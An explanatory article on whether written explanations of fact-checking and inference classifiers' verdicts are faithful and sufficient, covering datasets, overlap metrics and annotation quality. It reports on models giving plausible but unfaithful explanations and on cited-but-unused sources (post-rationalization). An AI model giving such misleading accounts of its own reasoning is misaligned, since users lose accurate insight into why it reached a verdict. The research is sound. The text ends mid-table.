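# Testing whether written explanations of classifier verdicts are faithful and sufficient

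## What would make an explanation of a verdict faithful or sufficient?

In automated fact-checking, a classifier reads a claim together with some evidence, often sentences from Wikipedia, and assigns a label, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". In natural language inference, a similar task, the classifier reads a pair of sentences and labels whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In both tasks, the label is the classifier's verdict. Many systems also return an explanation, because a person who has to act on a verdict can do little with the label alone.

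*EX-FEVER* (2023), a dataset of more than 60,000 claims with written explanations, includes the claim that Queen's song "Bohemian Rhapsody" belongs to a 1975 album released on 21 December 1975. According to one Wikipedia article, Freddie Mercury wrote the song for the album *A Night at the Opera*, and according to another, that album came out on 21 November 1975, so the verdict is "refuted". An extractive explanation copies its material from the input, so here it would be the two Wikipedia sentences, or perhaps only the album's title and the November date. A free-text explanation is newly written. The dataset's free-text explanation for this claim connects the song to the album, then states that the album came out on 21 November, not 21 December.

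### Faithfulness and plausibility

Both explanations read well, but that doesn't show that either one describes how the model reached its verdict. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on natural language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing how convincing an explanation is to people with how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its prediction. They called the first plausibility and the second faithfulness.

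Suppose the classifier refuted the Queen claim because similarly worded claims in its training data were mostly false, and the dates played no part. The free-text explanation would still be true and persuade readers, but it would be wrong about why the classifier reached its verdict. An accurate explanation would point to the claim's wording, and most people would find it absurd.

Classifiers do pick up such shortcuts. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) reports a test for them on *FEVER* (2018), a dataset of some 185,000 claims that much fact-checking research relies on. A classifier built on the language model BERT saw only the claims, with no evidence, and chose the right one of three labels 61.7% of the time. Always giving the same label would have scored 33.3%, and the better of two classifiers that read the evidence scored 69.7%. The guidelines for *EX-FEVER* discouraged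 annotators from writing false claims by inserting "not" or "never", because models tend to associate negation with the label "refuted".

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of plausible but unfaithful explanations with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that such an explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

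Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as something an explanation method either has or lacks. An explanation is an approximation that leaves information out, so it must diverge from the process it describes on some inputs, and a researcher who looks for a counterexample will find one. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful on some inputs but not on others. This seems right, but it requires a scale for measuring faithfulness, which they left to other researchers to develop.

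### Grounding

An explanation is grounded when the source text supports its statements. The explanation of the Queen verdict is fully grounded, however the classifier reached that verdict. If a classifier misread the album's date, an explanation that repeated the misreading would be faithful but ungrounded.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with grounding, partly because work on systems that retrieve and cite documents has often used the first word to mean the second. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the cited document supports the statement, and as faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document,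 or it may have produced the answer from its parameters and then found a document to match, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which one happened.

Altering the documents can show whether a model took a claim from them or from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false variant throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have recalled it from memory. Across six open models from 2024, with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory, and the rate rose with size within one model family. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off.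 In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

The usual automatic check is a natural language inference classifier, which tests whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary passages, but it fits their experiment less well, because the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory and a more accurate classifier should have detected this.

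### Three senses of sufficiency

An explanation can be sufficient to reach a verdict in at least three senses. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) traces the sufficiency requirement to a 2016 paper by Lei and colleagues, who wanted extracts to be short and to be enough for the prediction without the full text.

An extract has model sufficiency if the model reaches the same verdict when it receives only the extract. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for extractive explanations, turned this into a score. An explanation has reader sufficiency if a person can reach the verdict from it alone. Evidence has evidential sufficiency if it warrants the verdict, regardless of who, if anyone, reads it. Under FEVER's instructions, annotators judged whether the sentences they had selected would, by themselves, give them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the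 claim. This test doesn't distinguish reader sufficiency from evidential sufficiency, but that does little harm as long as annotators don't rely on their own knowledge.

An explanation can be sufficient in one sense but not in another, as an example from *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), a competition built on the dataset, shows. The claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Two sentences together support it: one places the riots in Los Angeles County, and the other states that Los Angeles County is the most populous. Without the second sentence, the extract does not warrant the verdict, because nothing in it concerns population. Only a reader who already knows that Los Angeles County is the most populous will arrive at "supported". A language model that learned this fact in training will probably return "supported"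 too, and the extract will then pass a test of model sufficiency. About 17% of the claims in the competition needed more than one sentence as evidence.

Conversely, two sentences may together settle a claim but still baffle a reader because one begins with "he" and the person's name appears only in the rest of the article. Free-text explanations often can't be understood without the input. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) repeats an example from earlier work: the explanation "A woman is not a person" could accompany "contradiction" or "entailment", depending on the sentences it is about.

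Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, measured how often models reach a verdict that the remaining text no longer supports. They had language models check claims and cite the sentences they relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds after the first answer. Once the evidence is gone, the correct verdict is "not enough information". On FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B (a small open model from 2024) kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 32% after the fourth, while GPT-4o-mini kept 45% and 22%.

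Some of the persistence after one deletion does not indicate a fault, because FEVER's annotators did not mark every sentence that could support a claim, and a model may have cited the wrong one. That explanation is less convincing by the fourth round. The most persistent model was a version of Llama that Deng and colleagues had fine-tuned in the standard way on claims and their evidence. It was initially right on 96% of claims and kept 89% of that accuracy through all four rounds. However, its training data contained no claims labelled "not enough information", so it had little opportunity to learn that answer.

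### Three orders of reason and verdict

Whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its verdict depends partly on which of the two is produced first and what information each is based on. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three arrangements of the input *x*, the verdict *y* and the explanation *z*.

**Predict, then explain:** *p*(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*)

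The classifier reaches a verdict from the input, and a generator then writes an explanation given both the input and the verdict. Because the explanation is written afterwards, it cannot affect the verdict and can at best report how the classifier reached it. Suppose two classifiers both refute the Queen claim, one by comparing the dates and the other from the claim's wording. A separate generator that receives only *x* and *y* gets identical material in both cases and will write the same sort of explanation. If it writes about the dates, it is right about the first classifier and wrong about the second. A generator that shares the classifier's internal states has more information but may not use it.

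**Explain, then predict:** *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Now the verdict can depend on the explanation. Chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes steps before it answers, has the same formula. But the second factor still includes *x*, so the predictor has the whole input and can reach a verdict without using the explanation.

A stricter design removes *x* from the second factor, which becomes *p*(*y* | *z*). With extracts, this means that one component selects words and another predicts from those words alone. Because the words left out cannot influence the predictor, many researchers counted such extracts as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, showed that this design does not guarantee faithfulness. The selector processes the whole text, so it can determine the verdict itself and encode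 it in its choice of words, for instance by picking words from the start of the text for one label and from the end for the other. To test for such signals, they trained another classifier on the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For one design, it recovered the verdict on film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. As they concede, this does not prove that the predictor used the signal. A selector can also base the verdict on one word and select another. In a review that calls a film about Iran interesting but too short, the selector might respond to "Iran" but select "disappointed". The extract would then look reasonable but omit the word that determined the verdict.

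Free-text explanations have the same problem and another one. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a model that explains first must implicitly choose a verdict before it explains, because what it should explain depends on the verdict. Without the input, the predictor may also have too little information. In their experiments with the language model T5, a predictor given the answer choices and human-written explanations of commonsense questions was right 85% of the time, and 90% of the time when it also had the question. For natural language inference the gap was only one point, probably because the annotators were instructed to write explanations that could stand alone.

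**Both together:** *p*(*y*, *z* | *x*)

A joint model permits dependence in either direction or none at all, since *p*(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*z* | *x*) is a special case of the formula. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a large model with spare parameters could learn to label and to imitate human explanations equally well without the two tasks sharing any information. In an early fact-checking system, described in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), one half of the model predicted a verdict on political claims, the other half picked four sentences from a journalist's report, and a layer between them let information pass. But the sentence-picking half learned from sentences that overlapped in wording with the journalist's own summary. Training rewarded it for resembling a human justification, and no part of the objective measured whether the verdict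 rested on the sentences it picked.

The rules of probability allow any joint distribution to be rewritten in either of the other two forms. The formulas therefore describe ways to produce *y* and *z*, and what may depend on what. None of them shows what actually depended on what in a particular case, which is what faithfulness concerns.

### Why every test is indirect

Researchers can't compare an explanation with the model's real reasons, because nobody has a record of them. They can read every number inside a network, but those numbers aren't labelled as reasons. Sun therefore treats all existing measures of faithfulness as proxies that rest on differing assumptions.

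People cannot reliably judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to train or test against. Comparing explanations with extracts marked by human annotators measures plausibility, as DeYoung and colleagues say of their own benchmark. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

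That leaves inference from behaviour, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions under the tests then in use:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. A method that explains them differently is then unfaithful.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them. An explanation that changes when the input barely does is then suspect. This can expose a bad method but hardly vindicate a good one, since that would mean checking an enormous number of inputs.
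- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. On this assumption one can delete the words an explanation names and watch whether the verdict changes.

All three are open to doubt. The last fails on the Queen claim, where the November date matters only in combination with the December date and the link from song to album. Some critics go further and argue that the tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another.

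Interventions can also disturb what they measure. When Abbas and colleagues planted false dates, about a quarter of their 14-billion-parameter model's records gave both the planted date and the true one, and said that the source seemed wrong. They also tried to distinguish answers drawn from memory from answers drawn from the passages without planting anything. The best of ten methods measured how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed word. It separated the two kinds of answer moderately well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Abbas and colleagues judged it too inaccurate to act on, because it detects whether the model had already learned a date, and the model may still have taken that date from the passage.

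## What do annotated explanation datasets contain, and what can they test?

Many datasets contain explanations of why a label is correct, though nobody can collect correct explanations of a model's reasoning. Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 65 such datasets of label explanations in 2021, over 90% of which came from human annotators. Their count predates later datasets such as *EX-FEVER*.

### Three kinds of annotation

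Wiegreffe and Marasović sort the datasets by the form of the explanation. Highlights are extractive explanations, in which annotators mark words, phrases or sentences in the input. Free-text explanations can add knowledge that isn't in the input. One of their examples pairs a sentence about a dog running on a race track with one about the dog running around his yard. The label is "contradiction", and the free-text explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. An annotator could highlight "track" and "yard", but the reader would have to infer the connection between them.

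Structured explanations also use ordinary language but follow a fixed form. For WorldTree, a dataset of elementary-school science questions, the researchers wrote single-sentence facts and linked them through shared words into a graph, averaging 6.3 facts per question. Other datasets limit annotators to a small set of connecting phrases. Nearly all the structured datasets in the review concern question answering, so most tests on verdicts use highlights or free text.

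### How people built the main datasets

The largest dataset in the review is e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which has about 569,000 sentence pairs. Paid crowdworkers explained the labels of SNLI, an existing natural language inference dataset. A worker saw both sentences and the label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote an explanation. For a contradiction, workers had to highlight words in both sentences, but for a neutral pair they were allowed to highlight words only in the second. The explanation had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words and include other words to connect them. The guidelines also asked for explanations that made sense without the sentence pair. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three.

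Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions, using a similar procedure with looser rules. Workers had to highlight part of the question and write at least four words. The prompt was to explain why "the predicted output" was the most appropriate answer, although no model had predicted anything and the workers were shown the correct answer. A later dataset, ECQA, has new explanations for the same kind of question, and these also cover why the other options are wrong.

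The annotators of *FEVER* read a claim and the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, chose the label themselves rather than being given one, and recorded the sentences that justified it. They knew which article the claim came from, but not which sentence. Claims labelled "not enough information" have no evidence sentences.

Two fact-checking datasets take their explanations from journalists. *Where is your Evidence* (Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan, 2018) introduced LIAR-PLUS, which starts from 12,836 statements that the American site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". For each statement, a program copied the summary at the end of PolitiFact's article, or the last five sentences if there was no summary, and deleted the sentence containing the verdict.

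*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) introduced PUBHEALTH, a dataset of health claims and explanations scraped from fact-checking and news sites. Kotonya and Toni chose not to filter the explanations by what the text was originally written for. As a result, the explanations in the 4,103 entries from Associated Press and Reuters, about a third of the dataset, are summaries of news stories. The claims in these entries are headlines, and the label is always "true". One headline reports that families told US lawmakers about deaths from the drug heparin. Its explanation describes a bereaved man who urged lawmakers to protect patients, which adds detail but gives no reason to believe the headline.

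*EX-FEVER*'s annotators wrote both the claims and the explanations. They combined information from two or three linked Wikipedia articles into a true claim, then altered it to make a false claim and an unverifiable one. The explanation of a true claim had to give the minimum information needed to support it, with one sentence per article. The explanation of a false claim also had to identify the part that conflicts with the articles.

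| Dataset | Items with explanations | Form | Who chose the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | about 569,000 sentence pairs | highlights and free text | earlier annotators |
| CoS-E | 8,560 questions (first version), 10,962 (second) | highlights and free text | earlier annotators |
| ECQA | 10,962 questions | free text | earlier annotators |
| FEVER | about 136,000 of 185,445 claims | sentences | the person who marked the evidence |
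| LIAR-PLUS | 12,836 claims | free text | PolitiFact |
| PUBHEALTH | 11,832 claims | free text | fact-checkers and reviewers; for news headlines, the dataset's creators |
| EX-FEVER | 61,265 claims | free text | the person who wrote the claim |

### Training on explanations

Researchers use these datasets to improve a model's verdicts, to teach models to explain, and to evaluate the explanations that models produce.

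The gains in accuracy have been uneven. Rajani and colleagues added human explanations to BERT's training data, and its accuracy on questions without explanations rose from 63.8% to 65.5%. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network to explain as well as label, its accuracy stayed at 84%. Alhindi and colleagues reported a larger gain. When they gave a simple classifier the journalists' justifications as input, its score on the six PolitiFact ratings rose from 0.25 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. But the classifier also had the justifications at test time, and no justification is available for a claim that a journalist hasn't yet investigated.

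Many of the systems that researchers now test were trained to imitate the explanations in these datasets. Camburu and colleagues built one network that predicted a label and then explained it, and others that explained first and passed only the explanation to a second network for labelling. They graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand. The network that predicted first gave correct explanations for about 35% of the pairs it had labelled correctly. The best network that explained first gave correct explanations for 64% of all 100 pairs, but its label accuracy over the whole test set was about two percentage points lower. Part of the gap in explanation quality arose because they selected the network that predicted first for label accuracy alone. These were small networks from 2018, and the percentages are only of historical interest.

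### Scoring overlap

To evaluate an explanation automatically, researchers usually measure how much it overlaps with the reference explanation. DeYoung and colleagues use two scores for extracts. Intersection over union compares two spans of text, *A* and *B*, by dividing the number of words they share by the number they cover together:

IOU(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

A model's span counts as a match if its overlap score with any reference span exceeds 0.5. Precision is the share of the model's selections that are right, and recall is the share of the reference that the model found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It can be calculated over spans or over individual words, and the word-level version is called token F1.

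Suppose an annotator checking the Queen claim marks "A Night at the Opera" and "released on 21 November 1975" in the article on the album, and a model marks "21 November 1975" and "fourth studio album". The two date spans share three words and together cover five, so their IOU is 0.6 and they match. The other spans don't match, so precision, recall and span F1 are all 0.5. At the word level, three of the model's six words are among the annotator's ten, so precision is 0.5, recall is 0.3 and token F1 is 0.375. If the model had marked only "November 1975" for the date, the IOU would have been 0.4, the date spans would not have matched, and span F1 would have been zero.

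For free text, a common choice is ROUGE, a family of scores from summarisation research. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. Neither measures whether the explanation is true. Take the reference "The album came out on 21 November 1975, not 21 December 1975." An explanation that swaps the two months is false, but it has the same words and the same adjacent pairs, so it gets a perfect 1.0 on both scores. "Its release was in November, a month earlier" is correct but gets 0.1 on ROUGE-1 and zero on ROUGE-2.

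Camburu and colleagues ran into this problem with BLEU, a similar score from machine translation. Explanations from the network that predicted before explaining scored 22.4 against two human references, and a third human explanation scored 22.5 against the same two. By this measure the network was as good as a person, but most of the explanations the researchers graded by hand were wrong, so they stopped relying on the score.

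### Why overlap does not measure faithfulness

The main limitation is that the reference explains the correct label, which a better measure of similarity would not change. The annotator has never seen the classifier, so the reference is the same for every classifier, whatever each one relied on. An extract that reveals a shortcut will overlap little with the reference, while a plausible but unfaithful extract will score well. When the verdict is wrong, the reference explains a label that the classifier did not assign. Restricting the comparison to correct verdicts avoids only that mismatch, so overlap is still evidence only of plausibility.

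Even when a model is accurate, overlap with human highlights may not be a good guide to faithfulness, because the model may rely on different evidence than people do. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite experiments on highly accurate models in which human highlights were not always enough to reproduce the prediction and did not always contain everything that supported it.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared the two properties directly. They fine-tuned two small models, BERT-base and BART-base, on SNLI and FEVER, and extracted three types of highlight:

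- single words
- pairs of words, one from each part of the input (for instance, one from the claim and one from the evidence)
- pairs of longer spans, again one from each part

The importance scores came from three standard methods, based on the model's attention weights, its gradients and the effect of removing words. With three methods, two models and two datasets, there were 12 comparisons.

To measure comprehensiveness, they masked progressively more of the top-ranked words and recorded how often the verdict changed. They masked the same number of words for each of the three types, since span pairs cover more text and would otherwise have had an advantage. They then measured how well each ranking agreed with human annotations.

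Single words were the most comprehensive type in seven of the 12 comparisons and word pairs in the other five. Span pairs were never the most comprehensive, but they generally agreed better with the annotators than single words did. For BERT on FEVER, span pairs scored 67 to 72 out of 100 for agreement, and single words scored 57 to 61. Sun and colleagues suggest that span pairs include context that makes them coherent to a reader but does not affect the model's prediction. They conclude that comprehensiveness trades off against agreement with people, so the most faithful highlights may be less plausible.

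This supports the argument against overlap, with some qualifications. Sun and colleagues measured faithfulness by both comprehensiveness and model sufficiency, and span pairs did best on model sufficiency in seven of the 12 comparisons. The human annotations also consisted of linked spans and words, which probably favoured highlights of the same form. On FEVER, even randomly chosen span pairs agreed with the annotators better than single words from any of the three methods (67.5 for BERT, against 61 at best). Much of the agreement therefore came from the form of the highlights, regardless of what the model had used. This makes agreement an even weaker guide to faithfulness, but the trade-off may also partly reflect how the researchers built the span pairs. They tested no larger models, and Sun's 2026 thesis reprints the study unchanged.

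Overlap is a rough measure even of plausibility. If a film review contains the word "great" twice and the annotator highlighted one occurrence, a model that highlights the other is equally convincing but scores zero. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting several explanations per item where more than one is valid. They also warn against comparing a model that must highlight all the relevant material with annotators who had to mark only enough to support the label. Researchers can't always tell which kind of annotation they have. DeYoung and colleagues classified the e-SNLI highlights as roughly comprehensive, but Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that the dataset's guidelines accepted a single piece of evidence for contradictions and neutral pairs.

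### What the datasets contribute to tests of faithfulness

Tests that change the input need examples where we know how the change affects the correct verdict, and the fact-checking datasets supply many. Annotators made the false claims in *EX-FEVER* by altering true ones, such as by replacing "American" with "Australian". A researcher can give a classifier both versions and, without needing a reference explanation, check whether the classifier's explanation mentions the altered word when the verdict changes.

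*EX-FEVER* also contains examples with evidence deleted. To create about 4,500 of the unverifiable claims, roughly half of those that involve three articles, the annotators kept a true claim and removed one article at random. The claim's wording stays the same, but the correct verdict changes from "supported" to "not enough information". A classifier that still returns "supported" must be relying on something other than adequate evidence, such as memory or the claim's wording.

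Deletion is less conclusive on FEVER because its annotators left some evidence unmarked. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert with no time limit added 34 sentences of evidence, mostly from lists of his films. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* reduced this problem by having annotators judge any new evidence that the competing systems retrieved, and adding it to the test set.

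Explainers trained on these datasets are useful to test because researchers know what information each component received. Camburu and colleagues trained networks on only the second sentence of each SNLI pair, which is too little to justify most labels. On the first 100 test pairs, the network that predicted labels got 66 right, while the one that wrote explanations got about 7. They took this as evidence that shortcuts help much less with explanations than with labels. A model that writes a correct explanation may still have used a shortcut, however, because a model that sees both sentences could take its label from the second and use both to write the explanation.

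Researchers can compare the evidence that is sufficient for a model with the evidence that humans judged sufficient, such as FEVER's evidence sentences. A model that needs fewer sentences than the annotators did may be relying on memory, as with the Rodney King claim. Under FEVER's strict guidelines, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold both nationalities.

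Some highlights cannot serve this purpose. In one neutral pair from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the second describes a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The pair is neutral because the first sentence does not mention running, but the annotator could highlight only the second sentence, and a highlight cannot mark missing information. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise against using such highlights to develop or evaluate extractive explanations.

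## How reliable are human-written explanations, and what do they cost?

Researchers who have closely read reference explanations have found many poor ones, even in the most widely used datasets. This matters because anyone who trains or scores a model against these references assumes they are good.

### Errors in e-SNLI

e-SNLI's crowdworkers wrote their explanations in a form that rejected any that had fewer than three words or copied either sentence. Camburu and colleagues then graded 1,000 random explanations by hand, scoring each *k*/*n* if it gave *k* of the *n* arguments it needed. An explanation that only inserted the two sentences into a stock phrase scored zero, because a phrase like "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]" could accompany any neutral pair.

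They listed these templates (56, according to Wiegreffe and Marasović) and searched the whole dataset for explanations within a few edits of a template. The search matched 11% of the explanations, and annotators wrote new ones for those pairs. The final error rate was 9.62% overall, with rates of 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs.

These figures seem inconsistent. SNLI has about the same number of pairs for each label, so the three rates should average about 12%. An overall rate of 9.62% is possible only if fewer than a fifth of the sampled pairs were entailments. The sample may have been uneven, or one of the figures may be wrong.

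Camburu and colleagues give two reasons why entailment was the hardest label to explain. Workers had an incentive to be brief, so they often gave one argument where several were needed. The second sentence of an entailment pair is also often almost contained in the first, so workers could do little but repeat it. The grading rules probably contributed too, because an explanation of entailment had to justify everything in the second sentence that was missing from the first, while the other two labels needed only one correct point.

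Much of the writing stayed formulaic after the repair. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that Camburu and colleagues later identified 28 label-specific templates that most e-SNLI explanations still followed. One template for entailment was "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović defend some of these templates, since "jogging is another form of running" is a good reason. But phrasing tied to one label can reveal the verdict by itself.

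e-SNLI is also less varied than one would expect from 6,325 workers. They wrote an average of 86 explanations each, but the standard deviation was 403, so a small number of people wrote a great deal. These figures imply that a randomly chosen explanation comes from a worker who wrote, on average, nearly 2,000. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite evidence that models can learn the habits of individual annotators when there is only one annotator for every 100 to 1,000 examples. They apply this warning to e-SNLI using an average of 860 explanations per worker, which can't be right because it implies 5.4 million explanations, ten times the actual total. The warning is still reasonable because the explanations are so unevenly distributed among workers.

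### CoS-E and its repair

CoS-E's explanations are much worse. Rajani and colleagues used similar automatic checks and acknowledged that many explanations remained noisy, but considered the quality good enough to train a model. The second version of the dataset contains the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] 529 times. "Health complications" appears 134 times, once to explain why someone fills a printer with ink. "This word is the most relevant" and its variants appear 522 times. Wiegreffe and Marasović attribute the first two to workers who copied and pasted. Together, the three make up about 11% of the dataset.

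Most of the other explanations contribute little. One researcher on *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) read every explanation in the second version's development set and judged that 88.45% added no background knowledge. This is one person's judgement, but the failing is serious for commonsense questions, because the missing knowledge is usually the reason for the answer.

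*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) cites another sign of poor quality. A different team wrote new explanations for some of the questions, and the originals had a very low BLEU score against them. This evidence is weaker because BLEU is a poor measure of quality.

ECQA tried to fix the problems with CoS-E's explanations by collecting new ones. Each combines one-sentence explanations of every answer option into a single text. One question asks what results from applying for a job, and the answer is "being employed". CoS-E's explanation is "being employed applying for job". ECQA's explanation is that an application leads to an interview, which leads to employment, and that applying "may not result in the other options". This improves on CoS-E by supplying a step that the question leaves out, but it only asserts that the other options are wrong.

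Datasets that researchers assemble automatically also have faults. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) describes a check of LIAR-RAW, which pairs claims with news reports, in which one researcher examined 100 random items and accepted 38. Many sentences broke off early, and an earlier processing step had apparently replaced every form of the verb "to be" with "be". The check covered claims and reports, not written explanations, but nobody can judge whether an explanation is grounded in a report if the report is garbled.

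### What the annotation cost

*EX-FEVER* is unusual in reporting what its crowdworkers were paid. They received 130,000 yuan in total for about 60,000 items, or about 2.2 yuan (roughly 30 US cents) per item. This covered the claim and the label as well as the explanation, so the cost of the explanation alone is unknown. The paper doesn't report the time per item, so an hourly wage can't be calculated.

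Camburu and colleagues describe in detail how they collected e-SNLI, but they do not report the pay, the time per item or the total cost. Wiegreffe and Marasović list the quality controls for both e-SNLI and CoS-E, but no costs for either. LIAR-PLUS and PUBHEALTH reuse published journalism that news organisations had already paid for, so the datasets' creators did not have to pay for explanations.

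*EX-FEVER*'s low price covered closer supervision than the other crowdsourced datasets had. Its annotators trained for two weeks, and inspectors returned inadequate work with suggestions until it passed. The paper doesn't report an error rate, but as evidence of quality it reports that a classifier trained on the reference explanations reached 99.29% accuracy. That accuracy could come from good explanations or from stock phrases, such as "there is no information", that appear with only one label.

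### Can people explain their labels?

Better pay and supervision can reduce careless work. Tan (2022), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, raises a problem that they may not solve, which is that people may be unable to give valid explanations for some tasks. He begins by distinguishing three things that researchers call explanations:

- **Proximal mechanism.** This describes how the label follows from the text. One FEVER claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The evidence is a sentence introducing the album and another that begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". A proximal mechanism would be that "It" refers to the album and that the date is the date of release.
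- **Evidence.** This is the relevant part of the input, here the two sentences. Tan holds that evidence alone does not explain anything, because it doesn't show how it leads to the label.
- **Procedure.** This is a rule that someone can follow without understanding why it works, much as people use cash machines. To find married couples in news text, one could look for the words "and his wife" between two names.

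All extractive explanations are evidence in this sense. Proximal mechanisms are closest to what people usually mean by an explanation, but they are hard to collect. Tan gives an e-SNLI example in which the first sentence says that bikers ride on a stone road while spectators watch, and the second says that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition, which is irrelevant to the label.

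Researchers have also asked annotators different questions. "Why does this input have this label?" is too open-ended to be useful, so researchers substitute narrower questions. For film reviews, one team asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and another asked for all the words that reflected the sentiment. Both sets of words are called highlights, but a model that matches one may not match the other.

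Tan gives several reasons to doubt people's ability to explain labels. In what he calls discovery tasks, the label comes from the world rather than from human judgement, as with the effect of a medical treatment or the popularity of a tweet. People may not be able to predict such labels, let alone explain them. Even when people can predict a label, explaining it requires more understanding. For example, most drivers know that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say in detail why.

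People are also poor at reporting their own mental processes. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people justified race-based preferences by pointing to legitimate information about the candidates. Annotators may therefore be wrong about their own reasons, much as a model's explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Everyday explanations are also always incomplete, since nobody sets out every step from first principles. Tan adds that people readily explain incorrect labels, and therefore doubts that their explanations can serve as a standard.

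These arguments apply to some verdicts more than others. Tan classes natural language inference as an emulation task, in which models learn to reproduce human judgements, and distinguishes applying agreed rules of entailment from reporting one's thoughts. An explanation of the Queen verdict is correct if it shows that the dates conflict, even if its author reached the label another way. An incomplete explanation also does little harm here, as long as it includes the step a reader would miss.

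The objections are stronger for health claims, where the truth depends on trials that a layperson can't assess, and for ambiguous sentence pairs. e-SNLI's workers had to explain labels that other people had chosen. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that annotators often disagree about labels in natural language inference, and that someone who doubts a label can only guess why it is right. They recommend having the same person choose and explain the label, or at least asking the explainer whether they agree with it.

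### Having a model write the explanations

Researchers began to replace human authors with language models in 2020, when Stammbach and Ash used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write explanations for FEVER and created the e-FEVER dataset. *EX-FEVER* correctly notes that nobody can guarantee the quality of automatically generated explanations, but it doesn't report how many errors e-FEVER contains. CoS-E shows that human authorship doesn't guarantee quality either.

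*EX-FEVER*'s own experiments give a better reason for caution, because they show that a model can write explanations similar to the human references and still get many verdicts wrong. On 1,000 test claims, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), given three worked examples, wrote explanations that scored 0.60 on ROUGE-1 against the human references. A smaller model fine-tuned on the human explanations scored at most 0.55, though it had to work from documents found by a retrieval system. With three examples, however, ChatGPT got only 59% of the verdicts right.

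*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared GPT-3's explanations with human ones. The researchers gave GPT-3 8 to 24 worked examples, followed by a new item with its correct label, and asked it to explain the label. Three crowdworkers then chose between GPT-3's explanation and the one in the dataset, for 250 items per dataset. The worked examples first contained crowdworkers' explanations, which the researchers later replaced with 115 they had written themselves.

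In a further experiment, GPT-3 wrote five explanations per item and a filter model chose one. The filter was trained on crowdworkers' yes-or-no judgements of whether an explanation was acceptable. The table gives the percentage of judgements that favoured the human explanation, then the percentage that favoured GPT-3's. The rest were ties.

| Dataset | Crowdworkers' examples | Researchers' examples | Researchers' examples and filter |
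|---|---|---|---|
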